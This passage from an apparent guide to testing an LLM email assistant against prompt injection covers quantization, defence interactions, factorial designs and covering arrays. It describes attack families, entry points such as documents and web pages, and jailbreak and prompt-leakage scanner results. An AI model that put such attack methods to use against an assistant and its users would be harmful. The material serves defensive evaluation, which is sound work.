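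Quantization can also change a model's behaviour when nobody has tampered with it, and the size of the change may depend on how testers measure it. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 order-management tasks under five system prompts. During a task, one tool call failed temporarily, and the model had to try again and finish the job. The study measured reliability rather than attack success, but security evaluations face the same design problems.

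Hu introduced failures only into tasks that a version had first completed without them, a common way to screen tasks. The table shows the 8-bit Llama's lead over the 4-bit Llama under one of the prompts, in percentage points. Lenient scoring accepts an expression such as "200 × 0.5" as an answer, while strict scoring requires the number itself and exact formatting.

| Tasks counted | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
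|---|---|---|
| Those that each version completed without a failure | −17.5 | −42.9 |
| Those that both versions completed without a failure | 0 | −33.3 |
| All 20, counting unscreened tasks as failures | +28.3 | −15.0 |

Under lenient scoring, the 8-bit version passed the screening on 19 tasks and recovered 82.5% of the time on those. The 4-bit version passed on 10 tasks and always recovered on those. Over all 20 tasks, that gives 0.825 × 19/20 ≈ 78% for the 8-bit version and 1.00 × 10/20 = 50% for the 4-bit version. Strict scoring reversed this result because 30 of the 8-bit version's 38 successful runs submitted a sum, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version.

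The effect of precision also depended on the prompt. On ten tasks that both versions of Qwen could do, the 4-bit version was 50 points ahead under a prompt written as numbered rules, and the 8-bit version was 35 points ahead under one written as terse commands. Under one of the prose prompts, they were about 3 points apart, so a tester who had used only that prompt might have decided that precision could be ignored. A comparison of precisions under one prompt may therefore not hold under another. The study is small, and the prompts differ in content as well as style, so it doesn't show which feature of a prompt matters.

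The same error can occur in tests of prompt injection. Testers often attack an assistant only on tasks that it can complete without an attack. If the 4-bit version can complete fewer tasks, its attack success rate is measured on a different and probably easier set. Testers should compare the two versions on the tasks that both can complete, and report results for the full set separately.

### How a defence can raise another risk

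A defence built to stop one attack may make others easier or harder, but testers often measure it only against the attack it was built to stop. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed the published evidence on seven kinds of defence and eight risks, mostly for classifiers. They listed 14 of the 56 pairings of defence and risk as unexplored. The table shows some of their findings.

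| Defence | Evasion | Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Reconstructing training data or inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on manipulated inputs) | lower | higher | higher |
| Outlier removal (dropping unusual training records) | lower | higher | unexplored |
| Differential privacy (adding noise during training) | higher | lower | lower |
| Group fairness (equalising results across groups) | higher | higher | lower |
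| Explanations (showing which inputs mattered) | higher | higher | higher |

Their explanation is based on overfitting, which makes some privacy attacks easier, and memorization, which is how much a model retains about individual records. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between how the model behaves on records it has seen and on new ones.

Testers can predict how an untested combination of a defence and an attack will affect risk by finding a property of the model that both depend on and giving each link a sign. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between seen and new records (+), and a larger difference helps the attacker (+), so the predicted risk goes up. Differential privacy reduces the difference (−), so the predicted risk goes down. If several shared properties give conflicting predictions, an expert has to decide which one dominates,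 and testers then check the prediction with an experiment.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tested two such predictions on census data. They predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. With ten input attributes, fairness training raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, however, it barely changed the error.

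They also predicted that publishing explanations would help an attacker infer the make-up of the training data, in this case whether 50% or 10% of the people in it were women. With one explanation method, the attack was right 48% of the time on a model with about 6,000 parameters, which is no better than guessing, and 70% of the time on one with about 730,000. The two models were about equally accurate at their main task. Testing only the small model would have suggested that the explanations were harmless.

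Both predictions held, but the researchers picked these two pairings because they already had the code. They also say the framework shows correlations, not causes. The framework is a good way to decide what to test first, but a predicted decrease in risk doesn't justify skipping a test.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) later found similar effects in language models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, they compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. Of the 166 comparisons on risks that the defence did not target, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change. Most of these changes were for the worse, and some risks more than doubled. In four cases, the team also gave the original model a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning. This did not reproduce the increase in risk, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain it.

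The strength of the attack also mattered here. Some defended models looked safer when Meng and colleagues simply asked for private data, but leaked more under an attack designed to extract it. A weak test may therefore get the direction of a side effect wrong, not just underestimate its size. All these defences changed the model's weights or training, so the results provide little evidence about filters outside the model.

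Testers can use an existing library, *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), to test a defence against unrelated risks. It provides attacks, defences and measures for eight risks through one interface. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller found that none of 11 earlier libraries supported such tests. They built *AMULET* for image and tabular classifiers, then extended it to a language model with three billion parameters.

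For the email assistant, the testers should run at least one strong attack against each defence for each of the other risks in the threat model. The input filter, for instance, could create an availability problem. If an attacker adds suspicious text to a thread, the filter might block the thread, and the user would never hear about a genuine message.

### When two defences conflict

A company that faces several risks will want several defences, but one may undo another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a way to predict such conflicts without running the combination. Under an older rule, two defences work together if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). The new method, Def\Con, adds a check of how each defence works.

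If both defences act at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it can overwrite the earlier one. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, some owners watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor in its training data, so that they can recognise stolen copies. On a dataset of clothing images, the watermark worked 99.9% of the time before fine-tuning meant to remove backdoors and 10.2% of the time afterwards, about the same as in a model that was never watermarked.

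The researchers first checked Def\Con against eight combinations from earlier papers, and it predicted seven correctly. They then ran 30 new combinations on two image datasets, and counted a conflict if either defence did worse than it had alone on either dataset. Def\Con predicted 27 of these correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs, was 81%, compared with 36% for the older rule. Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the three wrong cases, which raised the balanced accuracy to 86%.

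All three of Def\Con's errors were missed conflicts, among the 25 pairs of defences it declared compatible. In one, the researchers applied adversarial training and then removed some of the model's parameters (pruning) to get rid of backdoors. Accuracy on manipulated face images fell to zero, from 37% with adversarial training alone. All five conflicts that Def\Con predicted were real, though adjusting the settings removed one of them on one dataset. A predicted conflict is therefore a good reason to reconsider a combination, but pairs predicted to be compatible still need testing.

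Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences one pair at a time, so it would miss a conflict that appears only when three are combined. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan report a few combinations of three that worked, but they built these from pairs that had already worked.

The same reasoning applies outside training. Suppose one defence puts markers around text from strangers so that the model won't obey it, and a filter then strips out the markers while tidying the text. Each defence might work well alone, but the two together would work no better than the filter. If a company will ship two defences together, the evaluation should include the pair as a separate value of the defence factor.

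### Deciding what to vary

Varying every setting in the catalogue would make the grid far too large. Testers can sort the settings by who can change each one and when.

The deployment fixes some settings, such as the temperature in a product where users can't change it. Testers can hold these settings at their real values and record them exactly.

Users or attackers can change other settings, such as memory or the entry point, so the evaluation should vary them. Testing only the default values assumes that nobody will change them, even though attackers have a strong incentive to do so.

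Developers are likely to change some settings after release, often including the system prompt and the surrounding software. If testers know what a setting will change to, they can test both values. If not, they can hold the setting constant, as long as the company agrees to repeat part of the evaluation when the setting changes. If users can change a setting now and developers may change it later, testers should vary it in the initial evaluation and retest after developers change it.

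A short trial can show that a setting is worth varying, but it is rarely large enough to rule a setting out. If attacks succeed about 30% of the time, 50 attempts at each of two values leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the difference in success rate. The trial should also use at least two system prompts, because Hu's comparison depended so much on the prompt.

For the email assistant, the sorting might come out like this:

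| Setting | Who can change it | Decision | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Company, often | Hold at the release version; retest after edits | Security under any other wording |
| Outgoing actions | User | Vary: read-only, can-send | None between these two |
| Memory | User | Vary: off, on | None between these two |
| Retrieval | Attacker supplies text; company sets the search | Vary the entry point; make sure the text is retrieved | How often an attack would be retrieved in a real mailbox |
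| Sampling | Company | Hold at the shipped temperature | Security at other temperatures |
| Precision | Model providers for hosted models; company for model C | Hold at the versions that will run | Security of any other quantized version |
| Fine-tuning | Nobody at present | Hold: none | Security of a tuned assistant |
| Surrounding software | Company, often | Hold at the release build; retest after updates | Security of later builds |
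| Defence | Company | Vary: none, input filter, tool-call policy | Security with both defences on |

Adding attack family and model gives the six factors and 432 configurations mentioned at the start. The company plans to ship only one of the two defences, so it is reasonable not to test them together. If it later decides to use both, the existing results will not show whether they conflict.

The system prompt is the hardest setting to justify holding constant, because the company edits it often and small studies suggest it can matter a lot. Testing a second prompt would double the grid to 864 configurations but add only 2 × 17 = 34 pairs to the existing 119, so a test set that aims to cover pairs can include it with little extra work.

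Testers should report each result with the settings they held fixed. For example, they could give the highest attack success rate they found for the release build, with its system prompt, temperature and model files, across the attacks, entry points, defences, memory settings and permissions they tried. Saying only that "the assistant resists prompt injection" claims too much. If one update changes several of the fixed settings, testers should repeat the attacks with all the changes in place, since some failures appear only when components change together.

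## Measuring the effect of each factor with factorial designs

After choosing which factors to vary, testers may want to know how much each one matters. For example, the company with the email assistant might ask how much memory adds to the risk, or whether the tool-call policy helps model B as much as it helps model A. Whether testers can answer these questions depends on which set of configurations they run.

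### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest plan is to start from a baseline configuration and change one factor at a time. For the email assistant, this takes the baseline plus one run for each of the 11 other values, or 12 configurations instead of all 432. Each difference from the baseline has only one possible cause. But the testers never make two changes together, so they miss 49 of the 119 pairs of values and learn nothing about interactions between factors.

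*Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* describes a bearing that lasted five times as long when engineers increased two factors together, the osculation (closeness of fit) of the outer ring and the heat treatment of the inner ring. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers changed only one factor at a time.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) used a similar plan to test which defences stop which attacks. The attacks came from five categories of the OWASP Top 10, a community-maintained list of risks for language model applications. A scanner sent 17 kinds of probe to four small test servers. One had no defences, one had only a refusal filter that rejects known attack phrases, and one had only budget controls, including a limit of five requests per second. The last had both, plus authentication for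 its tools and a filter that removes credentials. The table shows how many vulnerable responses the scanner found.

| Category | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (here, tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
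| Unbounded consumption (running up costs) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget controls appeared to stop jailbreaks because the scanner sent requests so quickly that the server rejected many of them for exceeding the rate limit. The controls never check the content of prompts, and when Maiorano sent 60 other prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the controls blocked none of them. The result therefore depended on request speed, which the original plan did not vary.

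Maiorano acknowledges that this single-axis design does not separate interaction effects from additive ones. For example, a rate limit might strengthen the refusal filter by giving an attacker fewer chances to find a wording that gets through. Results from the fourth server can't show whether this happens, because it adds two other controls at the same time. Separating all the effects would require testing all 16 combinations of the four groups of controls. The servers contained no language model, and ten runs on each gave identical counts, so the 40 runs could instead have covered all 16 combinations twice.

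Adding up separately measured effects can also give the wrong total. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that search a set of documents before answering a question. The three largest improvements in search quality, measured separately, predicted a combined gain of 46.6%, but a system with all three gained only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain. The study measured quality, not security, but defences can overlap in the same way, so a second filter adds little if it catches mostly the same attacks as the first.

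One-at-a-time plans can still work well for finding improvements. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements Than Orthogonal Arrays* used data from five full factorial experiments on engineering systems to simulate adaptive plans, which keep each change that helps and build on it. Under some conditions, these plans outperformed orthogonal arrays, a kind of balanced design, on average. An attacker can use the same approach if each step raises the success rate a little. But it would miss the failure described earlier, which needs both memory and sending.

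### Main effects and interaction effects

A factorial design combines the changes. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, define the main effect of a two-valued factor as the difference between the average outcomes in two halves of the design, one for each value. For factors A and B, let y₁₀ be the result with A on and B off, and so on. Then:

main effect of A = (y₁₀ + y₁₁)/2 − (y₀₀ + y₀₁)/2

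main effect of B = (y₀₁ + y₁₁)/2 − (y₀₀ + y₁₀)/2

interaction effect = (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

The interaction effect is the effect of B when A is on, minus the effect of B when A is off. Chang and Li halve this number so that an interaction is a difference between two averages, like a main effect. Both versions are common, so readers need to check which one a study reports.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested language models as email agents that decide whether to follow or block the links in an email. The main experiment combined 11 models with 10 prompt strategies on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. The strategies changed the system prompt and the user prompt (the message that presents each email to the model) together, so the results could not show which prompt mattered. Litvak therefore ran a two-by-two experiment on two Gemini models, with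 neutral or security-oriented wording in each prompt. The table shows recall for Gemini 3 Flash, the share of phishing emails it blocked.

| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

system prompt: (98.5 + 85.7)/2 − (52.8 + 67.4)/2 = +32.0

user prompt: (67.4 + 85.7)/2 − (52.8 + 98.5)/2 = +0.9

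interaction: (85.7 − 98.5) − (67.4 − 52.8) = −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4

The user prompt's main effect is small because it averages a 14.6-point gain in recall with the neutral system prompt and a 12.8-point loss with the security system prompt. Testers who started with two neutral prompts and changed one at a time would have seen each change improve recall, and might have adopted both. Recall would then have been 85.7%, compared with 98.5% for the security system prompt alone.

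Part of this interaction was unavoidable. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline predicts a recall of 52.8 + 45.7 + 14.6 = 113.1%, so even perfect recall would have produced an interaction of −13.1 points. The rest reflects a real drop in recall. Because the user prompt helps with one system prompt and hurts with the other, the interaction would remain on a ratio scale or any other scale. The pattern was similar on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with main effects of +37.4 and +10.6 points and an interaction of −30.7 points.

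Litvak does not report how many legitimate emails the models blocked in each of the four cells. A model that blocks every email has 100% recall, and in the main experiment the most cautious strategy blocked 57% of legitimate emails, averaged over the 11 models. In the two-by-two experiment, the security system prompt made the Gemini models block more phishing, but it may have done so by making them block more email of every kind.

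### What a full factorial costs

A full factorial runs every configuration, so it can estimate every main effect and interaction among the chosen values. It also estimates main effects more precisely than a one-at-a-time plan with the same number of attempts. Suppose testers have 800 attempts for three on/off factors. A full factorial puts 100 attempts into each of the eight configurations, and every main effect compares 400 attempts with the other 400. A one-at-a-time plan puts 200 into each of four configurations, and each effect compares 200 with 200. At success rates near 30%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the full factorial and 9 for the one-at-a-time plan. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of teaching notes, criticizes one-at-a-time testing for the number of experiments it needs and the interactions it misses.

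The extra precision applies to a main effect, which is an average over the other settings and may not match the effect in any one of them. The user prompt's average effect of 0.9 points is an example. Testers should therefore check the interactions before reporting a main effect.

Full factorial designs are practical when there are few factors, even if some have many values. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports 5,040 runs that crossed nine models with seven defence conditions, with and without a memory attack. In Litvak's main experiment, one prompt told models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link, but allowed them to block a suspicious email even if they matched. Under this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8.2% of legitimate emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6%. Testing the prompt only on GPT-4o-mini would have made it look safe to use with any model.

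Testing every combination soon becomes too expensive as factors are added. Levy and colleagues had eight design choices with two to five options each, which made 30,720 configurations. They estimated that running them all would cost more than $600,000 in language model fees. Instead they used a D-optimal design, in which a computer selects the subset of configurations that estimates the chosen effects as precisely as possible. They planned 242 runs to estimate all main effects and pair interactions, but dropped 63 to save time and lost 12 to timeouts. That left 167 configurations, too few to estimate the 232 separate numbers those effects involve.

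The same count for the email assistant gives 1 overall average, 11 numbers for main effects and 49 for pair interactions. Testers would therefore need to test at least 61 of the 432 configurations to estimate them all, and more to check for interactions among three or more factors.

### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design leaves out a balanced part of the full design. This saves runs but causes aliasing, which means that two effects cannot be told apart from the data. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an extreme example with four runs of a chemical process. Both runs at 250° use a 1.0% catalyst and both runs at 200° use a 1.5% catalyst, so a change in yield could come from either the temperature or the catalyst. Litvak's main experiment had the same problem with its two prompts.

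A well-chosen fraction never ties two factors together like this, but it may tie a factor to an interaction between others. For example, testers might code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and run only the configurations of A, B and C whose codes multiply to +1. In every one of these runs, the code for A equals the product of the codes for B and C. The testers' estimate for A is then the main effect of A plus the interaction of B and C, defined as half the difference between B's effect with C on and its effect with C off.

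The resolution of a design shows how serious the aliasing is. In a design of resolution R, an effect involving p factors is aliased only with effects involving at least R − p factors. The second design in the table is an example from NIST.

| Resolution | Main effects aliased with | Pair interactions aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Pair interactions | Main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
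| IV | Three-way interactions | Other pair interactions | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V design to study five changes to a small language model. The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, rather than security. Of the 32 possible on/off configurations, Sengupta ran the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on: five with one change, ten with three and one with all five. Sengupta trained each configuration twice, with different random seeds.

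One of the changes adds a gate to the model's attention layers. Adding only the gate to the original model lowered the loss by 0.019, so someone testing one change at a time would probably have kept it. But across the 16 configurations, the gate raised the loss by an average of 0.0018, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043.

Sengupta also estimated the interaction between the gate and Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. The estimate was +0.0108 with one seed and +0.0124 with the other, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But this interaction is aliased with the three-way interaction of the other three changes, so either or both could have produced the effect. More repeats would only make the combined estimate more precise. To separate the two interactions, Sengupta would have to run some of the 16 configurations left out of the design. Aliasing can also hide effects, because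 two large ones with opposite signs can cancel out.

Plackett-Burman designs use even fewer runs. Chang and Li explain that these designs can test N − 1 on/off factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four, so 12 runs are enough for 11 factors. In the 12-run design, the estimate of each main effect also includes plus or minus one third of every two-factor interaction among the other ten factors, so the design is suitable only for a first screening. In one of Chang and Li's examples, drug researchers screened eight factors in 12 runs, then ran a full factorial on three of them.

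### A failure that half the design misses

Suppose an attack on the email assistant needs memory, permission to send mail and access to shared documents. It succeeds 40% of the time when all three are on and never otherwise. Testers can afford only four of the eight configurations, so they choose one of these two balanced halves:

| Half | Memory | Sending | Shared documents | Attack success rate |
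|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | On | On | On | 40% |
| First | On | Off | Off | 0% |
| First | Off | On | Off | 0% |
| First | Off | Off | On | 0% |
| Second | Off | Off | Off | 0% |
| Second | On | On | Off | 0% |
| Second | On | Off | On | 0% |
| Second | Off | On | On | 0% |

For any two factors, each half contains every combination of their values exactly once. Memory and sending, for example, are both on in one configuration, both off in another, and on one at a time in the other two. But a tester who ran only the second half would see no successful attacks, however many attempts they made in its four configurations.

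A tester who ran only the first half would find the failure but could easily misread it. The average success rate is (40 + 0)/2 = 20% with memory on and 0% with memory off, so memory appears to add 20 points. Sending and shared documents also appear to add 20 points each. In the full design, the main effect of each setting is only 10 points. The estimate for memory is too high because it also includes the halved interaction between sending and shared documents, which is another 10 points. In the second half, that interaction has the opposite sign, so the estimate is 10 − 10 = 0.

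If the three effects of 20 points were real and simply added up, the success rate would be 20% with exactly two settings on and −20% with none on. A success rate can't be negative, so this explanation is wrong. The tester can find the right one by running the three configurations with exactly two settings on. If the attack never succeeds in any of them, it needs all three settings.

Testers who can run only half of a design like this should choose the half that includes the combination with every factor set to the value that most helps the attacker. That would have found the failure here, but it depends on guessing those values correctly. A particular attack may work only with a setting that usually protects the assistant.

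### When high-order effects are not small

Fractional designs rely on the assumption that high-order effects, meaning interactions among three or more factors, are small. With eight on/off factors, a full factorial takes 256 runs and estimates 255 effects. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* counts 8 main effects, 28 pair interactions and 219 high-order interactions. If those 219 are close to zero, a full factorial is very inefficient. The assumption is often reasonable for outcomes that change gradually. In Sengupta's experiment, for instance, the largest estimated pair interaction was about an eighth the size of the largest main effect.

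A combination failure violates this assumption. Suppose the attack success rate is p points higher in one configuration of k on/off factors than in all the others. In the halved version, every effect in the full design then has the same size,

2p / 2^k,

from the main effects to the interaction of all k factors. With three factors and p = 40, all seven effects are 10 points. The three-way interaction is as large as any main effect, so a plan that assumes it is zero can fail completely.

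With more factors, the same failure is spread over more and smaller effects. Suppose six factors give 64 configurations, and attacks succeed 70% of the time in one of them and 30% of the time in the rest. Each of the 63 effects is then 1.25 percentage points in size. With 100 attempts per configuration, the margin of error on each effect is about 2 points, so an analysis of effects would probably miss the failure, although 70 successes in 100 attempts would be obvious in the raw results. Testers who use a factorial design should therefore also check the highest success rate in any single configuration.

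Factorial designs work well for explaining and comparing results, for example when deciding whether a defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks or which of two models it helps more. A covering array is usually better for finding rare failures.

For the email assistant, the company could use a full factorial design to find out whether the tool-call policy helps model B as much as it helps model A. Two models, policy on or off, memory on or off, and read-only or can-send make 16 configurations, or 1,600 attempts at 100 per configuration. At success rates near 30%, each main effect would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The interaction between model and policy, which is the difference between the policy's effects on the two models, would have a margin of about 9 points. The company could therefore detect a large difference between those effects, but not a small one. The result would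 apply only to the attack family and entry point used in the test.

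## Building a small test set that contains every pair or triple

Either half of the three-setting design above is a covering array for pairs. Simos and colleagues use the half that missed the failure as their introductory example. Covering arrays don't need the balance that factorial designs require for estimating effects, so they stay small even when there are many factors with different numbers of values.

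### What a covering array guarantees

*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) defines a covering array as a table with N rows, k columns and v possible values in each column. The array has strength t if, for every choice of t columns, each of the v^t possible combinations of values appears in at least one row. In a security evaluation, each row is a configuration and each column is a factor. The definition also works when factors have different numbers of values.

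If a failure needs particular values of at most t factors, at least one run in an array of strength t will contain them. Testers may still miss the failure because the attack works only some of the time or because another value in that run blocks it.

Each run contains only one combination of values for any given t factors, so the array needs at least as many runs as those factors have combinations. The t factors with the most values give the largest minimum. For the email assistant, that minimum is 4 × 3 = 12 runs for pairs and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 for triples.

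### Twelve runs for every pair

The array below meets the lower bound for pairs. The digits in each code give the attack family, model, entry point, defence, memory and outgoing actions, in that order, with values numbered from 0.

| Run | Code | Attack family | Model | Entry point | Defence | Memory | Outgoing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000000 | Plain | A | Email | None | Off | Read-only |
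| 2 | 011110 | Plain | B | Document | Input filter | On | Read-only |
| 3 | 022201 | Plain | C | Web page | Tool-call policy | Off | Can-send |
| 4 | 101201 | Obfuscated | A | Document | Tool-call policy | Off | Can-send |
| 5 | 112010 | Obfuscated | B | Web page | None | On | Read-only |
| 6 | 120111 | Obfuscated | C | Email | Input filter | On | Can-send |
| 7 | 202100 | Social engineering | A | Web page | Input filter | Off | Read-only |
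| 8 | 210211 | Social engineering | B | Email | Tool-call policy | On | Can-send |
| 9 | 221001 | Social engineering | C | Document | None | Off | Can-send |
| 10 | 300011 | Forged context | A | Email | None | On | Can-send |
| 11 | 311101 | Forged context | B | Document | Input filter | Off | Can-send |
| 12 | 322210 | Forged context | C | Web page | Tool-call policy | On | Read-only |

We can check it in four steps:

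- Each attack family has three runs, which include all three models, all three entry points and all three defences. That accounts for 3 × 12 = 36 pairs.
- Runs 1 to 9 contain every pairing of model with entry point, model with defence, and entry point with defence exactly once, for another 27 pairs.
- Every attack family, model, entry point and defence appears with memory both off and on, and with both read-only and can-send. These 13 values make 13 × 4 = 52 pairs.
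- Runs 1, 2, 3 and 6 contain the four combinations of memory and outgoing actions.

The total is 36 + 27 + 52 + 4 = 119, which is all of them.

At 100 attempts per configuration, the 12 runs take 1,200 attempts, compared with 43,200 for the full grid. They also need 12 tuned attacks instead of 36, because they include only 12 of the combinations of attack family, model and defence.

The array can also include the second system prompt considered earlier without adding runs. If the testers use the new prompt in runs 1, 5, 9, 11 and 12 and the original prompt in the rest, the 12 runs contain all 153 pairs.

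But many pairs appear only once. For example, run 2 is the only run that has memory on with a shared document, and it also has the input filter on. If the filter stops the attack, the testers learn nothing about how that pair behaves without the filter.

### How the size grows

According to NIST, the number of runs is roughly proportional to v^t log n, where v is the number of values per factor, n is the number of factors, and t is 2 for pairs or 3 for triples. Doubling the number of values per factor therefore requires about four times as many runs for pairs and eight times as many for triples, while doubling the number of factors adds comparatively few. NIST advises testers to use fewer than about ten values per factor, but sees no problem with hundreds of factors.

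The exact minimum is known for pairs of on/off factors. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give it as the smallest N for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where k is the number of factors, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six runs are enough for 10 factors, since C(5, 3) = 10, and ten runs are enough for 126.

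Higher strengths take more runs. The table shows the exact minimum for 18 on/off factors, which have 262,144 configurations. The last two figures are from Hiess and Kampel.

| Combinations covered | Lower bound from value counts | Fewest runs possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 8 |
| Triples | 8 | 18 |
| Four-way combinations | 16 | 36 |

Going from triples to four-way combinations doubles the number of runs here. Higher strength requires more runs because, in an array that covers every t-way combination, the runs with any given value of one factor must cover every (t − 1)-way combination of the other factors. If that factor has v values, the least-used one appears in at most 1/v of the runs, so the whole array needs at least v times as many runs as the smallest array that covers those (t − 1)-way combinations. For example, to cover every triple, each of the email assistant's four attack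 families needs its own runs covering every pair of the other five factors. That takes at least nine runs per family, or 36 in all.

One factor with many values can largely determine the size of the test set. Simos and colleagues model cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a web page that other people view. They divide the attack string into 11 parts with between 3 and 23 options each, which makes about 349 million possible strings. The two largest parts have 23 and 15 options, so covering every pair takes at least 23 × 15 = 345 strings. Testers who want a smaller test set should first try to merge similar values in the largest factors.

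Finding the smallest array can be very hard. Hiess and Kampel needed a computation that ran for almost 512 days to prove that 17 runs cannot cover all triples of 17 on/off factors. In practice, a few extra runs matter little, so testers can use a small array even if it isn't the smallest.

### How a generator builds an array

Most tools build arrays with greedy methods, which make the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. A widely used one is IPOG, which Tsuchiya (2019), in *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing*, describes step by step. To cover pairs for the email assistant, it works as follows:

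1. Sort the factors by number of values, largest first.
2. Write one run for every combination of the first two factors. Attack family and model give 12 runs, each with four factors still blank.
3. Add the next factor, entry point, to the existing runs. In each run, choose the value that covers the most pairs not yet covered.
4. If any pairs with the new factor are still missing, fit them into blank places in existing runs or add new runs.
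5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for defence, memory and outgoing actions.

Step 3 is called horizontal growth because it makes the runs longer, and step 4 is called vertical growth because it can add runs. To cover triples, the generator starts from all combinations of the first three factors instead of the first two.

Suppose the generator has put email, document and web page into runs 1, 2 and 3. In run 4, which combines an obfuscated attack with model A, email would add only one new pair, because model A already appears with email in run 1. Document would add two, so the generator chooses it. In run 5, which has model B, email and web page would each add two new pairs. If the generator picks web page, it can add two more in run 6 by choosing email, but if it picks email, no choice in run 6 adds more than one. A greedy method breaks the tie without considering run 6, so it may end up with more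 than 12 runs.

Other greedy methods build one complete run at a time. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) points out that finding the run that covers the most new combinations is NP-hard (no known method solves every such problem quickly), and that always finding it would still not guarantee the smallest array. Even so, the paper describes greedy methods as the best available for large problems.

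ACTS, a free tool from NIST, uses IPOG by default. According to NIST's *User Guide for ACTS*, the tool handles strengths from 1 to 6, can extend an existing test set when testers add a factor or value, and can check the coverage of a set made elsewhere. ACTS also includes several variants of IPOG. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) found that one variant, IPOG-F, produced smaller test sets on average but took more than an hour on three programs that IPOG finished in under two minutes.

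Microsoft's PICT reads a plain text file that lists the factors and their values. Its documentation, in a copy hosted by Nantes Université, says that the number of runs commonly varies by 5% to 10% with the random seed, so testers can try several seeds and keep the smallest test set. Both tools cover pairs unless the user asks for a higher strength.

### Thirty-six runs for every triple

A simple rule produces an array that covers all 439 triples for the email assistant in 36 runs, the fewest possible. Each attack family gets all nine combinations of model and entry point. The rule then sets the other three factors:

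- The defence code is c − model − entry point, where c is 0, 1, 2 and 0 for the four attack families in order. The result is taken modulo 3, so −1 becomes 2 and −2 becomes 1.
- Memory is on when the model and entry point have the same code.
- Sending is on when model − entry point is 1 (modulo 3), or when both codes are 0.
- For forged context, the last two settings are reversed.

Each row in the table stands for four runs, one per attack family. The memory and outgoing settings shown apply to the first three families.

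| Model | Entry point | Defence: plain, forged context | Defence: obfuscated | Defence: social engineering | Memory | Outgoing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email | None | Filter | Policy | On | Can-send |
| A | Document | Policy | None | Filter | Off | Read-only |
| A | Web page | Filter | Policy | None | Off | Can-send |
| B | Email | Policy | None | Filter | Off | Can-send |
| B | Document | Filter | Policy | None | On | Read-only |
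| B | Web page | None | Filter | Policy | Off | Read-only |
| C | Email | Filter | Policy | None | Off | Read-only |
| C | Document | None | Filter | Policy | Off | Can-send |
| C | Web page | Policy | None | Filter | On | Read-only |

The test set covers every triple that doesn't involve memory or outgoing actions. Each of the 36 combinations of attack family, model and entry point appears once. Within an attack family, each defence appears once with every model and once with every entry point, which covers the triples that include both attack family and defence. Each row also has all three defences, so every combination of model, entry point and defence appears.

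The next triples to check are those that include either memory or outgoing actions, but not both. Within each attack family, every model, entry point and defence appears with both settings of each switch. Every combination of model and entry point also appears with both settings of each switch, because the forged context runs reverse the settings. Each combination of model and defence appears with all three entry points across the first three attack families, and those three runs include both settings of each switch. Each combination of entry point and defence likewise appears with all three models, in three runs that include both settings of each switch.

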